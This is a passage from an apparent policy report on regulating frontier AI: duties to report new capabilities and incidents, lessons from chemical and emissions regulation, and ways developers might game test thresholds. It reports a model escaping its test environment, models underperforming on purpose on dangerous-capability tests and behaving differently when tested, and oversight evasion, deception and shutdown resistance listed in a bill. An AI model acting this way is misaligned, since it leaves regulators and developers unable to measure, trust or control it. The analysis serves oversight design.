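| Outside the plan | Predicting instability | Releasing the weights |

Such a plan would define when a change needs a new assessment, which SB 53 leaves to developers and the FRONTIER bill leaves partly to regulators. A change would need one if it wasn't on the approved list or if the new version failed its tests. The plan would also let the law cover inference compute without counting every user's requests, because the developer would need approval only to raise the limit on how much compute it offers.

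A general model would need much broader tests than a medical device does. Software that detects unstable patients has one task, and its manufacturer can measure how well it performs before and after a change. Training a general model to write better code might also make it better at hacking or at planning experiments. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for all the dangerous capabilities, whatever the purpose of the change. Approval should also expire after perhaps a year, because the tests will become outdated.

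The Cyber Resilience Act's two-stage notice is a better template for reporting discoveries. A developer could have 24 hours to tell the regulator that a model seems to have an important new ability, and 72 hours to provide an initial assessment. Several AI laws already set short deadlines for reporting incidents, so this approach would mainly extend those deadlines to discoveries that haven't yet caused harm.

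Drafters would have to define when a developer becomes aware of a new capability. European data protection authorities consider an organization aware of a leak once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. That standard is fairly clear for a stolen database but less clear for a mathematical result. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack from start to finish, so it could quickly see that the attack worked. The AES attack required too much computation to run. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If the clock started only when they were reasonably certain, the regulator would be notified about a month late. It would be better to start the clock when the developer finds a result credible enough to assign people to check it, and to let the developer withdraw the notice if the result turns out to be wrong.

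The final report needs a different deadline as well. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of a fix becoming available. An AI developer may never have a fix, so its final report might never fall due. A set time limit, like the one-month deadline for severe incidents, would avoid this.

The biggest difference between a dangerous ability and a software flaw is that the ability has no fix. A flaw is a mistake that the manufacturer can normally correct without taking anything away from users. The ability used to break HAWK is largely skill at original mathematics, and Anthropic expects designers of new ciphers to use it to find weaknesses before anyone relies on those ciphers. Training it out of the model, if that were possible, would probably make the model worse at mathematics in general. The developer could instead block requests about cryptography,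 limit them to vetted users or cap the computing spent on each problem, but each restriction would also hamper legitimate research.

A law can therefore require a software company to repair its product, but can't always require the same of an AI developer. In the HAWK case, the scheme's designers were the ones who could remove the danger, and they did so by withdrawing the scheme. If the flaw had been in a cipher already in use, thousands of companies would have had to replace it, which could take years. A duty to report new abilities should therefore include, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, a way to pass the warning to the people who can protect the systems at risk.

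## Duties to report what is found, and the record of chemical regulation

Officials can act on a dangerous ability only if they learn about it, and the developer usually learns first. Most AI laws require the developer to report after something has gone wrong. Since 1977, American chemical companies have had to report evidence of danger even before any harm occurs. Their record shows how much information such a duty can produce and how companies avoid reporting.

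### Deadlines after an incident

The EU's Code of Practice sets different deadlines for different harms, while the American texts apply one deadline to most incidents.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | Same |
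| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| FRONTIER bill | Critical safety incident, defined more broadly | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
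| All three American texts | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Law enforcement or, under the state laws, another suitable authority |

Samwald and colleagues give a developer longer to report a death than a stolen model, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the damage from a theft, and working out whether a model contributed to a death can take time.

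Reporting laws differ in when the clock starts, which can matter as much as the length of the deadline. The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could investigate for a month and then argue that it had only just discovered one. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes that argument harder, because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

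The EU Code also calls for much more information than California does. The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

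California and New York require every developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, but they fine only those with revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER bill would fine any developer above the compute threshold up to $1 million per violation and would count each day as a separate violation. The House referred it to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

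That week, a leading AI system escaped from its developer's test environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Houchin, who supports the bill, cited the escape as something that should not stay "behind closed doors". If the escape hurt nobody, California's law would probably not cover it unless the model had also deceived its developer. The FRONTIER bill covers any loss of control. It doesn't define that phrase, but an escape seems to fit.

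Settling such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the incidents they must report still had no settled definition.

### Reporting a danger before it does harm

Victims, journalists and the police can all reveal a harmful incident, but a worrying test result may be known only to a few employees. A duty to report such results therefore depends much more on the developer's honesty than a duty to report incidents does.

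The state laws come closest to such a duty in their rules on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this requires nothing from a developer that has made no assessment. A developer may commit to assessments in its own framework, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to do them. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER bill would instead require a summary of "an assessment", which suggests the developer must make one. The bill would also require the largest developers' outside assessors to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

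A separate bill goes further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report:

- attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down
- theft of a model's weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- an ability that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems
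- an ability that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up AI research
- a near miss that luck prevented, rather than the developer's safeguards

This bill would largely fill the gap that the HAWK discovery exposed. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the bill covers, giving particular weight to their capabilities, so coverage would not depend on a compute threshold. A developer would have to report once it knew or reasonably believed it had something to report, and could add details later.

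The word "unprompted" in the AI research clause is odd, however, because researchers normally tell a model what to work on. A developer could therefore argue that its model has never shown this ability unprompted. The weapons and hacking clauses, by contrast, may require developers to report every release if most leading models have these abilities, and officials would then have trouble picking out the important reports. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

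The bill would also prevent governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. They could still use the report to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty itself, and could bring a case using evidence they had obtained independently. This protection makes honest reporting less risky for the developer, but it could cause disputes, because an order restricting a dangerous model is both a response to a danger and a form of regulation.

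### Substantial risk under American chemical law

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the Act's reporting duty addressed concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed the dangers of their chemicals. One example was vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately" tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. In its guidance, EPA originally interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, but it has allowed 30 calendar days since 2003.

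A company may have to report a risk before it is sure the risk exists. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. A company should consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, but the more serious the effect, the less weight it should give to whether people are exposed. For cancer and birth defects, it should generally assume exposure, even with chemicals still in research that it believes nobody has come into contact with. The equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report a very dangerous ability even in a model that had never been used outside the company.

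EPA had found that some companies were weighing bad results, such as tumors in an animal study, against all their other evidence and deciding that they had nothing to report. The agency told companies to consider such results for immediate reporting, without further evaluation. AI developers can make the same mistake in good faith, as Anthropic may have done when it left its doubts about the AI-research threshold out of its public report in August 2026.

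### What an amnesty brought in

By 1990, EPA suspected that companies had many reportable studies in their files. Companies replied that EPA's fines discouraged them from looking. Searching old files might mainly have exposed a company to fines, because the law then allowed up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Withholding one study for a year could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

EPA responded with a one-time offer. Companies had three months from February 1991 to sign up and, under the original schedule, about six months to search their files. They would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in people that they had failed to report on time and $6,000 for any other late-reported study, up to $1 million in total. In return, EPA would not pursue them further for reporting those studies late. It warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign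 up.

More than 100 companies took part in the amnesty, and they turned in over 10,000 studies and reports. The EPA Alumni Association puts all substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at more than 20,000. If that total includes the amnesty submissions, they may account for about half of it.

The number of studies probably overstates how much danger companies had hidden. A company paid $6,000 per study until it reached the cap at 167 studies, after which it could submit more for free. Submitting a study also protected the company from a later fine for withholding it, so companies had reason to include doubtful ones. Even so, the response suggests that the duty had worked badly for more than a decade, and that companies reported far more once they knew what reporting would cost.

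Legislators could use the same approach when an AI reporting duty first takes effect. Developers already have years of test results, some of which they may have misread. A short period in which they could submit old results for a small penalty, known in advance, would probably produce more information than the threat of a large fine. This should be offered only once, because companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to wait.

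### DuPont and PFOA

PFOA is a long-lasting chemical that DuPont used to make some Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981, the company found it in the blood of pregnant workers and learned that at least one had passed it to her baby. In the mid-1980s, it detected PFOA in local drinking water, and by 1991 it had evidence that levels exceeded its own exposure guideline. EPA later alleged that DuPont should have reported these findings.

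In December 2005, EPA (2005) announced that DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The penalty was then the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had obtained under any environmental law. Seven of the eight alleged violations were of section 8(e), and the unreported information dated from 1981 to 2004. DuPont settled without admitting liability.

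The penalty was about two days of DuPont's profits that year. It also came very late. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $10.25 million paid 24 years later is worth only

$10.25 million / 1.05²⁴ ≈ $3.2 million

at the time of the decision. A company that expected to be caught eventually might still have saved money by staying silent.

EPA learned of the case from outsiders. Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing a farmer whose cattle were dying, obtained internal documents through a lawsuit and sent them to the agency in 2001. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, followed with a petition. In a press release on CSRwire, *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), the group said EPA had learned of the cover-up from its petition, though this gives Bilott too little credit.

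TSCA lets citizens petition EPA and sue to enforce certain requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*. The state AI laws leave civil penalties to the attorney general, and RAISE states that it creates no private right to sue over violations. California protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The FRONTIER bill contains no whistleblower protections.

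### Significant new uses

A chemical that is fairly safe in a sealed factory may be dangerous in a household spray. TSCA therefore lets EPA issue a rule designating certain uses of a chemical as "significant new uses". EPA considers how much of the chemical companies expect to make, and how the use would change the type, amount and duration of people's exposure. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting such a use. Since 2016, it has also had to wait for EPA to review the risk and take any action the law requires.

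In January 2024, for example, EPA applied this power to 329 chemicals related to PFOA that companies had not made or used for many years. Anyone who wants to start making one again must first go through a review.

A similar rule for AI could require developers to notify the regulator before connecting a model to automated laboratory equipment or publishing its weights. The FDA's plans for medical software instead list permitted changes. A list of restricted uses gives developers more freedom, but the regulator has to anticipate each dangerous use.

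Significant new use rules also apply to every company, which could be especially useful for AI. EPA often negotiates restrictions with the first company to make a new chemical, then uses one of these rules to extend them to later manufacturers. An AI regulator could likewise extend the protections required of one developer to a second developer whose model reaches the same ability. But like other rules triggered by a planned change, such a rule would not cover abilities that users discover in ordinary use.

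### REACH and the duty to update

The EU's main chemical law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and requires companies to provide data before they can sell a chemical. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The information it must provide depends mainly on the amount.

| Amount per year | Main health information added at this level |
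|---|---|
| 1 tonne | Basic toxicity tests |
| 10 tonnes | Short-term animal studies and a safety report |
| 100 tonnes | Longer animal studies, including effects on unborn young |
| 1,000 tonnes | Further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

Like training compute, tonnage is easy to measure but only roughly related to the possible harm. A company that makes 900 kilograms a year of a highly toxic substance doesn't have to register it.

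REACH adds a measured trigger, tonnage, to this predictive one. Companies must update a registration "without undue delay" when the tonnage or uses change, or when new knowledge about the risks would change their safety documents. The duty covers knowledge a company "may reasonably be expected" to have, so a company can't excuse itself by ignoring published research. This is stricter than section 8(e), which covers information the company has obtained. In 2020, the European Commission replaced the vague deadline with fixed ones, generally three months for a change in tonnage and six for new knowledge about risks.

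Companies have often neglected both duties. In 2018, ECHA checked 286 registrations in detail and found important safety information missing from 211, or 74 percent. ECHA mostly chose registrations it already had reason to worry about, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. Around the same time, companies had never updated nearly two-thirds of their registrations. Some of these may not have needed an update, but it's unlikely that nothing relevant had changed for so many chemicals.

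The rule that companies must supply data before selling a chemical proved weaker than it sounds. ECHA's initial check was largely automated for years and mainly confirmed that a company had filled in the required fields. When a later check found a gap, ECHA usually set a deadline for the missing data, and the chemical stayed on the market in the meantime. The law originally required detailed checks of only 5 percent of registrations in each tonnage band. The Commission raised this to 20 percent in 2020.

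AI regulators will have far fewer products to check than chemical regulators do. They could read every report from the few companies that train the largest models, if they have staff who understand the tests.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

DuPont looked for danger, found it and didn't report it. A company that never runs the test has nothing to report. Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to test anything, and for decades the rest of TSCA did little to make up for this. *Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, put the number of chemicals on EPA's list at about 72,000, of which 62,000 were already on sale when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. By 2005, EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of these 62,000.

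One reason was that EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were widely exposed to it, before it could order a test. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* found that TSCA generally left EPA to obtain data on existing chemicals, which was costly and time-consuming. EPA also had little data on new chemicals, estimating that only about 15 percent of companies' notices for them included health or safety test data. The cost of testing partly explains this, but companies also had little to gain from finding a bad result that they would have to report.

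A simple model shows when testing pays. A company tests if

B + qF > pC + c

On the left, B is the company's own benefit from testing, such as finding a fault before its customers do. F is the fine for skipping the test, and q is the chance of getting caught. On the right, p is the chance of a costly finding, C is the cost of the duty it would trigger, and c is the cost of the test.

Suppose, in millions of dollars, that B is 5, C is 100 and c is 2, with p at 0.3 and q at 0.5. Nobody has measured these values for an AI developer, so they are only an illustration. Testing has an expected cost of

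0.3 × 100 + 2 = 32

The company's own benefit covers 5 of this, and the expected fine has to cover the other 27:

0.5 × F > 27, so F > 54

The fine must exceed $54 million, but according to the New York State Legislature, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the framework promised the test, a first fine would raise the left side only from 5 to 5.5.

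With so small a fine, the company tests only when a bad result is unlikely. If F is 1, testing pays when

5.5 > 100p + 2, so p < 0.035

The company would test models with less than a 3.5 percent chance of a costly finding and leave the more worrying ones untested. The regulator would then receive reassuring results that were accurate but very misleading.

Fining companies for hiding bad results without also requiring tests can discourage testing. If a company would save $100 million by hiding a bad result and has a one-in-two chance of being caught, only a fine above $200 million would make reporting cheaper. But if the law imposed that fine and none for skipping tests, a company willing to hide results would stop testing. The fine for not testing therefore has to rise along with the fine for not reporting.

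### What changes the calculation

Under the FRONTIER bill, if a large developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, and a court treated every day as a separate violation, the maximum fine would pass $54 million after 54 days. However, a court might impose a much smaller fine, and it might not count one missed test as a new violation every day.

Damage to a company's reputation could matter more than the fine. If R is the business the company would lose when caught, the left side becomes B + q(F + R). With a fine of $1 million, R must exceed $53 million. That is about half a percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and a scandal could easily cost that much. But customers have to hear about the omission first, and the state laws keep incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential.

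Legal liability can also exceed any fine. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 lawsuits over PFOA, roughly 65 times the 2005 penalty. Let h be the chance that an undiscovered dangerous ability leads to harm that testing would have prevented, and L the damages the company would pay. This adds phL to the left side. If L is $1 billion and the fine is $1 million,

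5.5 + 0.3 × h × 1,000 > 32, so h > 0.088

Liability alone would then make testing worthwhile if the chance of harm was above about 9 percent. It would encourage testing less for rarer catastrophes, partly because a company can't pay more than it has. Liability can also discourage testing, since a company that tests, finds a problem and releases the model with imperfect safeguards leaves written evidence that can be used against it in court. Bilott, for example, built his case against DuPont on the company's own records.

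The benefit B probably varies a lot between abilities. Developers want to know how well their models write code, find software flaws and do research, because customers pay for those abilities. Anthropic looked for new attacks on encryption without a legal duty to do so, and published what it found. A developer gains much less from learning that its model can coach a novice to make a pathogen. Mandatory tests are therefore most useful for biological and chemical weapons, where developers have the least commercial reason to test.

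Lawmakers could also reduce C by making the first duty after a finding cheap. With no fine at all, the company in the example tests if

5 > 0.3C + 2, so C < 10

A confidential report and some additional monitoring might cost less than $10 million. But if the company expects an expensive restriction to follow, it will include that cost in C from the start. The AI Incident Reporting Act's limits on how governments can use reports would help, but they would also make some later action harder.

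Mandatory testing before release works differently. If a developer can't sell a model until an independent evaluator has tested it, the developer can't hide a skipped test, and it loses sales until the test is done. At $5 million a day in lost sales, a six-day delay would be enough to make testing worthwhile in the example. Drug approval gives companies the same incentive to run trials that will probably fail.

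A law could instead apply the costly duty by default and lift it if a test shows that the model is safe enough. The company would then pay C if it didn't test, and would have a 1 − p chance of avoiding that cost if it did. It tests if

B + (1 − p)C > c

5 + 0.7 × 100 = 75 > 2

The same duty now encourages the testing it previously discouraged, without any fine. The EU's classification of large models already works somewhat like this, because a developer can contest it with test results. A predictive trigger can therefore make a measured one work better by giving the developer a reason to test.

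Under the default, developers of harmless models must pay for tests or accept protections they don't need. The default also makes a clean result worth $100 million to the company in the example, which is a strong reason not to let that company choose the test or the tester.

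## How measured triggers can be gamed, and what limits it

A rule that requires testing, whether through fines or a default duty, can still leave the developer to choose how hard it tests, which version it tests and how it interprets the result. Each of these choices can keep a dangerous model below a threshold. Some would break the law, while others would be what Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call "avoision" in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, meaning conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. They found little documented avoidance of the EU AI Act, but they wrote before its duties for general-purpose models applied. Most of the evidence on gaming so far comes from companies' own policies, public rankings of models and other industries.

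### Weak elicitation

The simplest way to get a low score is to put little effort into testing. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt, it will score about 10 percent with one attempt per task and about 65 percent with ten independent attempts, where one success counts as solving the task. The specimen clause's alert level of 40 percent lies between these scores, so the number of attempts would determine whether the duty applied.

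A low score alone doesn't show whether the testers were careless, rushed or hoping for that result. Their records may show attempts that ran out of time, model refusals, or software errors that nobody fixed. After release, outsiders can repeat the test and see whether they get a higher score.

Developers sometimes test carelessly. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this deliberately to stay below a threshold. But intent would be very hard to prove, so a law should let the regulator order a new test without having to prove intent.

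### A convenient date or version

A developer can test a model before the last round of post-training, or before connecting it to new tools, and then release a more capable version than the one it tested. Company policies don't always prevent this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a METR count in which only nine of 12 published policies set requirements for how often to test.

Meta provided a public example of switching versions in April 2025. It submitted a model labeled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a website that ranks models through head-to-head comparisons, but released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick to the public. The submitted model briefly reached second place. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the site's submission policy as LMArena expected. The site published more than 2,000 of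 the comparisons and revised its rules.

Meta benefited from a high score, but a developer near a legal threshold would want a low one, and could get it the same way, by testing a different version from the one it releases. Outsiders could spot the difference in Meta's case because they could use the public version. A regulator could make such checks routine by requiring developers to register a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, then comparing it with the fingerprint of the released model. Every update would need a new fingerprint.

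### Training that lowers the score but not the ability

Ferrara reports that researchers have shown that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while remaining generally competent. A developer could therefore train a model to get a misleading score, but no developer is known to have done so to avoid a legal duty. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that in past cases where AI helped to undermine a test, the impulse to deceive came mostly from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that AI models can sometimes recognize a test and act differently during it.

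An outsider might become suspicious if a model did very well on general biology but very badly on questions about pathogens. But an honest developer could produce the same pattern by removing dangerous material from the training data, which may reduce the ability itself. To tell the difference, testers need permission to train the model further themselves. If a little training restores the ability, the low score understated the risk, whatever the developer intended.

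### A narrow reading of the threshold

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group said that the rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, so the group was in effect accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

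OpenAI denied this. It said it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Critics replied that the wording was clear and that, if it wasn't, OpenAI should have changed it before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

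OpenAI published its clarification of the disputed wording only once it had a model to which the rule might apply. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. A precautionary standard of proof would have required OpenAI to rule out such autonomy, which would have been difficult. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

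Outsiders could challenge this reading because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report. They couldn't do so if the threshold were in a confidential document. Companies in other industries have also designed products around legal categories. Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler, which designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck because trucks faced less burdensome environmental rules than passenger cars.

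### Prolonged internal use

A developer can postpone duties that begin at release, such as the public reports in California and New York, by keeping a model in-house. The EU Code's first full risk assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, although the Code also requires lighter tests throughout the model's life. A developer gives up less by holding back a model that is good at AI research, because it can benefit from the model without selling it.

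Long internal use doesn't prove gaming, because a careful developer may want to study a model before releasing it. Outsiders also have little evidence beyond leaks, accidents, and sudden jumps in ability between public models. In August 2026, State attorneys general (2026) relied on public reporting when they wrote to OpenAI about a July cybersecurity test involving an unreleased model, which OpenAI had described as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

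### A car that was clean only in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. A manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States until the EPA certifies that it meets pollution limits, and the standard test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) explains that Volkswagen's software detected official tests and switched on certain pollution controls. In ordinary driving it switched them off, which could improve performance and fuel economy.

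EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. On the road, they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Manufacturers already checked cars in use, and EPA tested a few dozen more each year, but neither program found the problem.

The study that exposed it was meant to show European lawmakers, using cars sold in the United States, that diesel cars could have low emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University, which measured exhaust with portable equipment as the cars drove. According to CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions center, the team tested three cars in spring 2013, both in the laboratory and on the road. The Volkswagens far exceeded the limit on the road, but a BMW met it, so the limit was technically achievable.

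The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. But regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. On September 3, 2015, nearly 16 months after the university team submitted its report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California officials that the cars had a "defeat device". The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and civil settlements worth many billions more.

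Later that September, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, without telling manufacturers what the extra tests would be. It tested all 2015 and 2016 light diesel models on the American market, and by November 2 it had accused Volkswagen of using defeat devices in larger engines as well. In Europe, limits had applied only when a car was produced, but from September 2017 new models also had to pass a road test. The EU initially allowed them to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise. A test that is harder to anticipate may also be harder to repeat exactly, and AI regulators would have to make a similar allowance.

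Ferrara thinks AI law could borrow from emissions enforcement by requiring comparisons between a model's behavior under test and in use, and giving third parties standing to act. But AI models would be harder for outsiders to check than cars. Safeguards hide dangerous abilities in ordinary use, the company hosting the model may be able to identify the testers, and no meter measures hacking ability. The comparison should work best for abilities that developers advertise. If a company told customers its model was excellent at finding software flaws but told the regulator it was poor at hacking, outsiders would have an obvious contradiction to investigate.

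### Stricter tests and outside testers

The EU Code's elicitation standard is meant to prevent weak testing. Samwald and colleagues require enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that would lower the score. They suggest that testers have, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work experience. Such testing takes money and scarce experts, and even a qualified, well-funded team can make a poor effort.

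A standard could also require the developer to report scores at several levels of effort. If the score was still rising at the highest level, it would be only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. This should require little extra testing, because testers could often calculate the lower-effort scores from runs they had already done.

Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to want a low score. The Code requires developers to have them test a model before release, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards, but it allows two exceptions. A developer can go ahead without them if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model counts as at least as safe as a reference model, which depends partly on scores from lightweight benchmarks. A developer whose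 own tests were weak might therefore avoid the outside testing most likely to show that they were.

Testing a version with few safeguards is also dangerous. According to the State attorneys general, OpenAI ran its agent in the July test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, in "what should have been an isolated environment". Giving outsiders access to such versions creates more opportunities for an accident or theft. Outside testers could work on the developer's own computers, which would reduce the risk of theft but make it easier for the developer to watch them. The Code forbids developers to store or analyze the testers' inputs and the model's outputs without permission, but testers would struggle to verify that a developer had complied.

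*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that developers announce before training who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Others could then check whether the developer kept its word. This would take little extra work, because the developer should already have a plan, but a developer could keep its word by promising very little testing.

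### Random samples of test output

For each relevant evaluation, the EU Code requires the developer to give the AI Office at least five random samples of what testers gave the model and what it produced. If a share f of all the test runs has some visible fault, such as a refusal or an attempt that stopped too early, the chance that k samples include at least one faulty run is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | Chance of seeing it in 50 samples |
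|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 39% |

Five samples are enough to reveal a crude failure that affects half the runs, but they will usually miss one that affects a tenth. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which are easy to send, although dangerous outputs need secure handling. Officials also need enough expertise to recognize a poor attempt at, say, planning a cyberattack.

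The Code lets the developer choose which test runs to sample, so the developer could pick only favorable ones. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring a numbered list of all the runs and choosing which ones to sample. Even then, the samples wouldn't show what the testers never tried.

### Audits and who pays for them

An auditor with access to internal records could use Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, to check which version of a model a developer tested, when it decided how to interpret a threshold, and how long it had used a model in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits cover internal use as well as released products. Such an audit would take a lot of staff time and give more people access to sensitive information.

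How much the auditor can verify depends on the type of audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest can they rule out major deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. A yearly audit is also infrequent for this industry. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between one audit and the next:

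2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Auditors have a reason not to upset the company that chooses and pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors.

There is good evidence from pollution control that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a system in which environmental auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution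 limit.

An AI regulator could assign and pay auditors in the same way, using fees from developers. But random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the company, and the pool for frontier AI is small. Rechecking an audit would also be harder, since it could mean repeating months of work inside an AI company instead of measuring a chimney's emissions again.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

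Amodei has called for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He says Anthropic has started working with such evaluators voluntarily, and that a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that people can learn much more from internal data and interviews than from a published report.

Embedded evaluators are probably the best remedy for prolonged internal use, because they can see a model months before the public does. The company has to trust them with its secrets, and they may need years of experience to recognize what matters. They may also start to think like the colleagues around them, or hope for a job at the company. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. The company can also end a voluntary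 arrangement, so a law would need to guarantee the evaluators' access and their ability to report directly to the regulator.

Employees may already know what an evaluator would take months to discover. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told California officials that the company's cars controlled emissions differently on the road than in tests. Volkswagen had not yet formally admitted this, but it had been selling the cars for years, so whistleblowers can't be the only safeguard.

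Legal protection makes it less risky for employees to report misleading tests. California's protection is narrow and could exclude an engineer who happened to notice one. The EU Code treats non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law also applies. Protection costs less than an audit, but officials must investigate reports that turn out to be wrong, and a careless report could leak dangerous information. Protection also doesn't help when everyone on the team believes a weak test is adequate.

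The remedies therefore work against different kinds of gaming.

| Way to avoid the trigger | Most likely to reveal it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Outside testers using their own methods | Whistleblowers, if staff think the test was good enough |
| Convenient date or version | Audit comparing the tested model with the product | Random samples of test output |
| Training that lowers the score | Outside testers who can train the model further | Random samples of test output |
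| Narrow reading of the threshold | Audit of how the developer applied its framework | Elicitation standards |
| Prolonged internal use | Embedded evaluators | Tests that begin just before release |

### Is a compute threshold harder to game?

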